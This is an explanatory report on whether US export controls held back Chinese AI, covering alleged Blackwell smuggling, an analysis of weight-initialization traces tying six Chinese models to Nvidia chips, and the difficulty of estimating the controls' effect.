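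The defence that worked for R1 does not apply to the 2026 models if their developers had newer chips. American officials and journalists had alleged this for some time. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was training its next model on smuggled Blackwells. Dealers allegedly let Nvidia or its partners install and test the servers in Southeast Asia, then took them apart and rebuilt them in China, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such sites. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that the chips were believed to be in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical signs of their use before releasing the model, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big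 release*.

### Traces of Nvidia chips in published weights

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of six Chinese models released since April. He concluded that their weights showed traces of Blackwell chips.

Kasanmascheff describes the method in detail in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. Before training, a developer fills the model's weights with random-looking numbers, which a program generates from a starting number called a seed. The same seed and settings always produce the same numbers. PyTorch, the most widely used software for this, divides the job among many parallel threads on the chip, which take turns filling positions. With 48 threads, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while with 40 it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who can recover the pattern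 can work out the number of threads, which depends on the chip.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gave the number of processing units on each type of chip, and 2,048 threads for each unit:

| Chip | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H800, H200) | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

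Training changes most of the starting values but can leave a few unchanged. For example, weights reserved for symbols that never appear in the training text may keep their original values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for ones that reproduced such values, then tested the best candidates on weights he had kept out of the search.

The matches were far too close to be luck. DePue calculated that the best accidental match among that many combinations would be about 8 standard deviations from chance, while the best match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385. When he ran the program on real chips, a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly, and an H100 reproduced none. The H100 also reproduced the surviving values of DeepSeek-V3, which fits DeepSeek's account of using H800s but cannot confirm it, because all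 Hopper chips leave the same trace. Barik reported that the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

An AMD chip could produce the same layouts if someone disabled about half of its 304 processing units. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash by checking 377 values that Nvidia and AMD chips calculate differently; 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not do the same for the other five models, but a company would have had to configure its AMD chips very oddly to produce their layouts.

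The larger uncertainty is whether the developers went on to train the models on Blackwells. A company could generate the starting values on one Blackwell server and train the model on something else, or build a new model on old weights. Kimi K3.1-Pro, for instance, is a further-trained version of K3, so the six models represent at most five main training runs. The report, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, claimed only that the trace "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwells did the training. The trace also does not show where the chips were. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot had bought servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. The trace would look the same in either case, and renting in Thailand did not then clearly break American rules.

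Outsiders had only partly checked the study by mid-November. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he did not name, had confirmed the results. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* cited an analysis that found that the public files left out two of the six models and that no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips. Since others can download the weights and rent the chips, the remaining checks should be fairly easy to do.

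DePue estimated that the five runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells in total, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. He was not confident in these figures, which assume that the same type of chip did all the training. Epoch's estimates imply that smugglers brought in around 140,000 Blackwells in 2025. If enforcement had stopped nine out of ten, the remaining 14,000 would have been enough for all five runs, if these companies had got them. The loss would still have hurt the developers, who need many more chips for experiments and for serving customers. But the small number needed for training helps explain why Fist and Grunewald wanted to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips, and why even a large reduction might not show up in the best models.

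Critics and supporters of the controls can both use the study. Mahadik observed in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that it raises doubts about enforcement but also challenges the idea that China is catching up, if its leading developers still depend on Nvidia. The study particularly weakens the argument that these models prove China no longer needs American chips.

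### What would have happened without the controls

Determining whether the controls held back Chinese AI would require comparing the models China has with those it would have had if BIS had never acted. Chinese companies might have been behind even without the controls, so the size of the current gap is not enough to tell. The gap has narrowed since 2025, but without the controls it might have narrowed faster or closed.

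Several other influences make the comparison harder. Smuggling and renting gave Chinese developers more compute than the rules intended, so the gap probably understates what well-enforced controls would do. Washington changed the limits repeatedly. Beijing, for its own reasons, restricted purchases of the H20 and H200, which added to the shortage. The effects of the two governments' policies are also hard to separate. For example, DeepSeek seems to have lost time in a failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips. Chinese officials had encouraged the attempt, but the company would have had less reason to make it if Nvidia's best chips had been freely on sale.

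Distillation also makes the measured gap harder to interpret. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, so the new model benefits from some of the compute used to build the stronger one. Kratsios accused Moonshot of extracting information from Anthropic's models on a large scale to build K3. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought K3's results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", while thezvi considered it clearly part of the explanation. To the extent that distillation helped, the gap shows how quickly Chinese companies can follow American ones, not what they could do with their own compute if they had nobody to follow.

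Economists often handle this kind of question with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in a similar group it did not:

effect = (change in China) − (change in the comparison group)

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy and that the policy did not affect the comparison group. Neither assumption holds here. American developers are the most obvious comparison group, but they may have bought chips that would otherwise have gone to China. They can also read what DeepSeek publishes, while Chinese developers learn from American models. European developers have different funding and staff, and they also have access to the same techniques.

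Comparing Chinese companies with one another avoids some of these problems. DePue found that the latest models he examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still had Hopper traces, unlike those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. If newer chips made a large difference, DeepSeek and Moonshot should be clearly ahead, but the evidence is mixed. AISI gave the same range of four to seven months for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, while Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in both cyber tests. K3 also came out later and is the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The companies that obtained Blackwells may also have been stronger to begin with. A proper comparison would require knowing which chips each company trained on. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found that more than 40 percent of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site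 gave no sign of their training chips.

The sudden ban on H20 chips in 2025 is the cleanest natural experiment available on the effect of the controls, but it would barely have affected a model released later that year. The ban lasted only three months, companies had chips in stock, and smugglers supplied better ones.

Another approach is to model what would happen under different rules, as the Institute for Progress (IFP) did for the proposed sale of Nvidia's B30A to China. It estimated that a cluster of B30As would cost about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, Nvidia's best chip at the time. If the sale had been allowed, Chinese developers could have bought supercomputers as powerful as those of American developers at a similar cost. This gives a good idea of how much computing power the controls withhold, but predicting the effect on Chinese models requires assuming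 how much extra compute would improve them, which is the point in dispute.

The effect on compute is therefore much better established than the effect on models. Chinese companies pay high prices for smuggled chips, send engineers abroad to use rented ones, and still seem to struggle to serve their customers. These problems have probably delayed their models, but the measured gaps are compatible with a delay of anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year.
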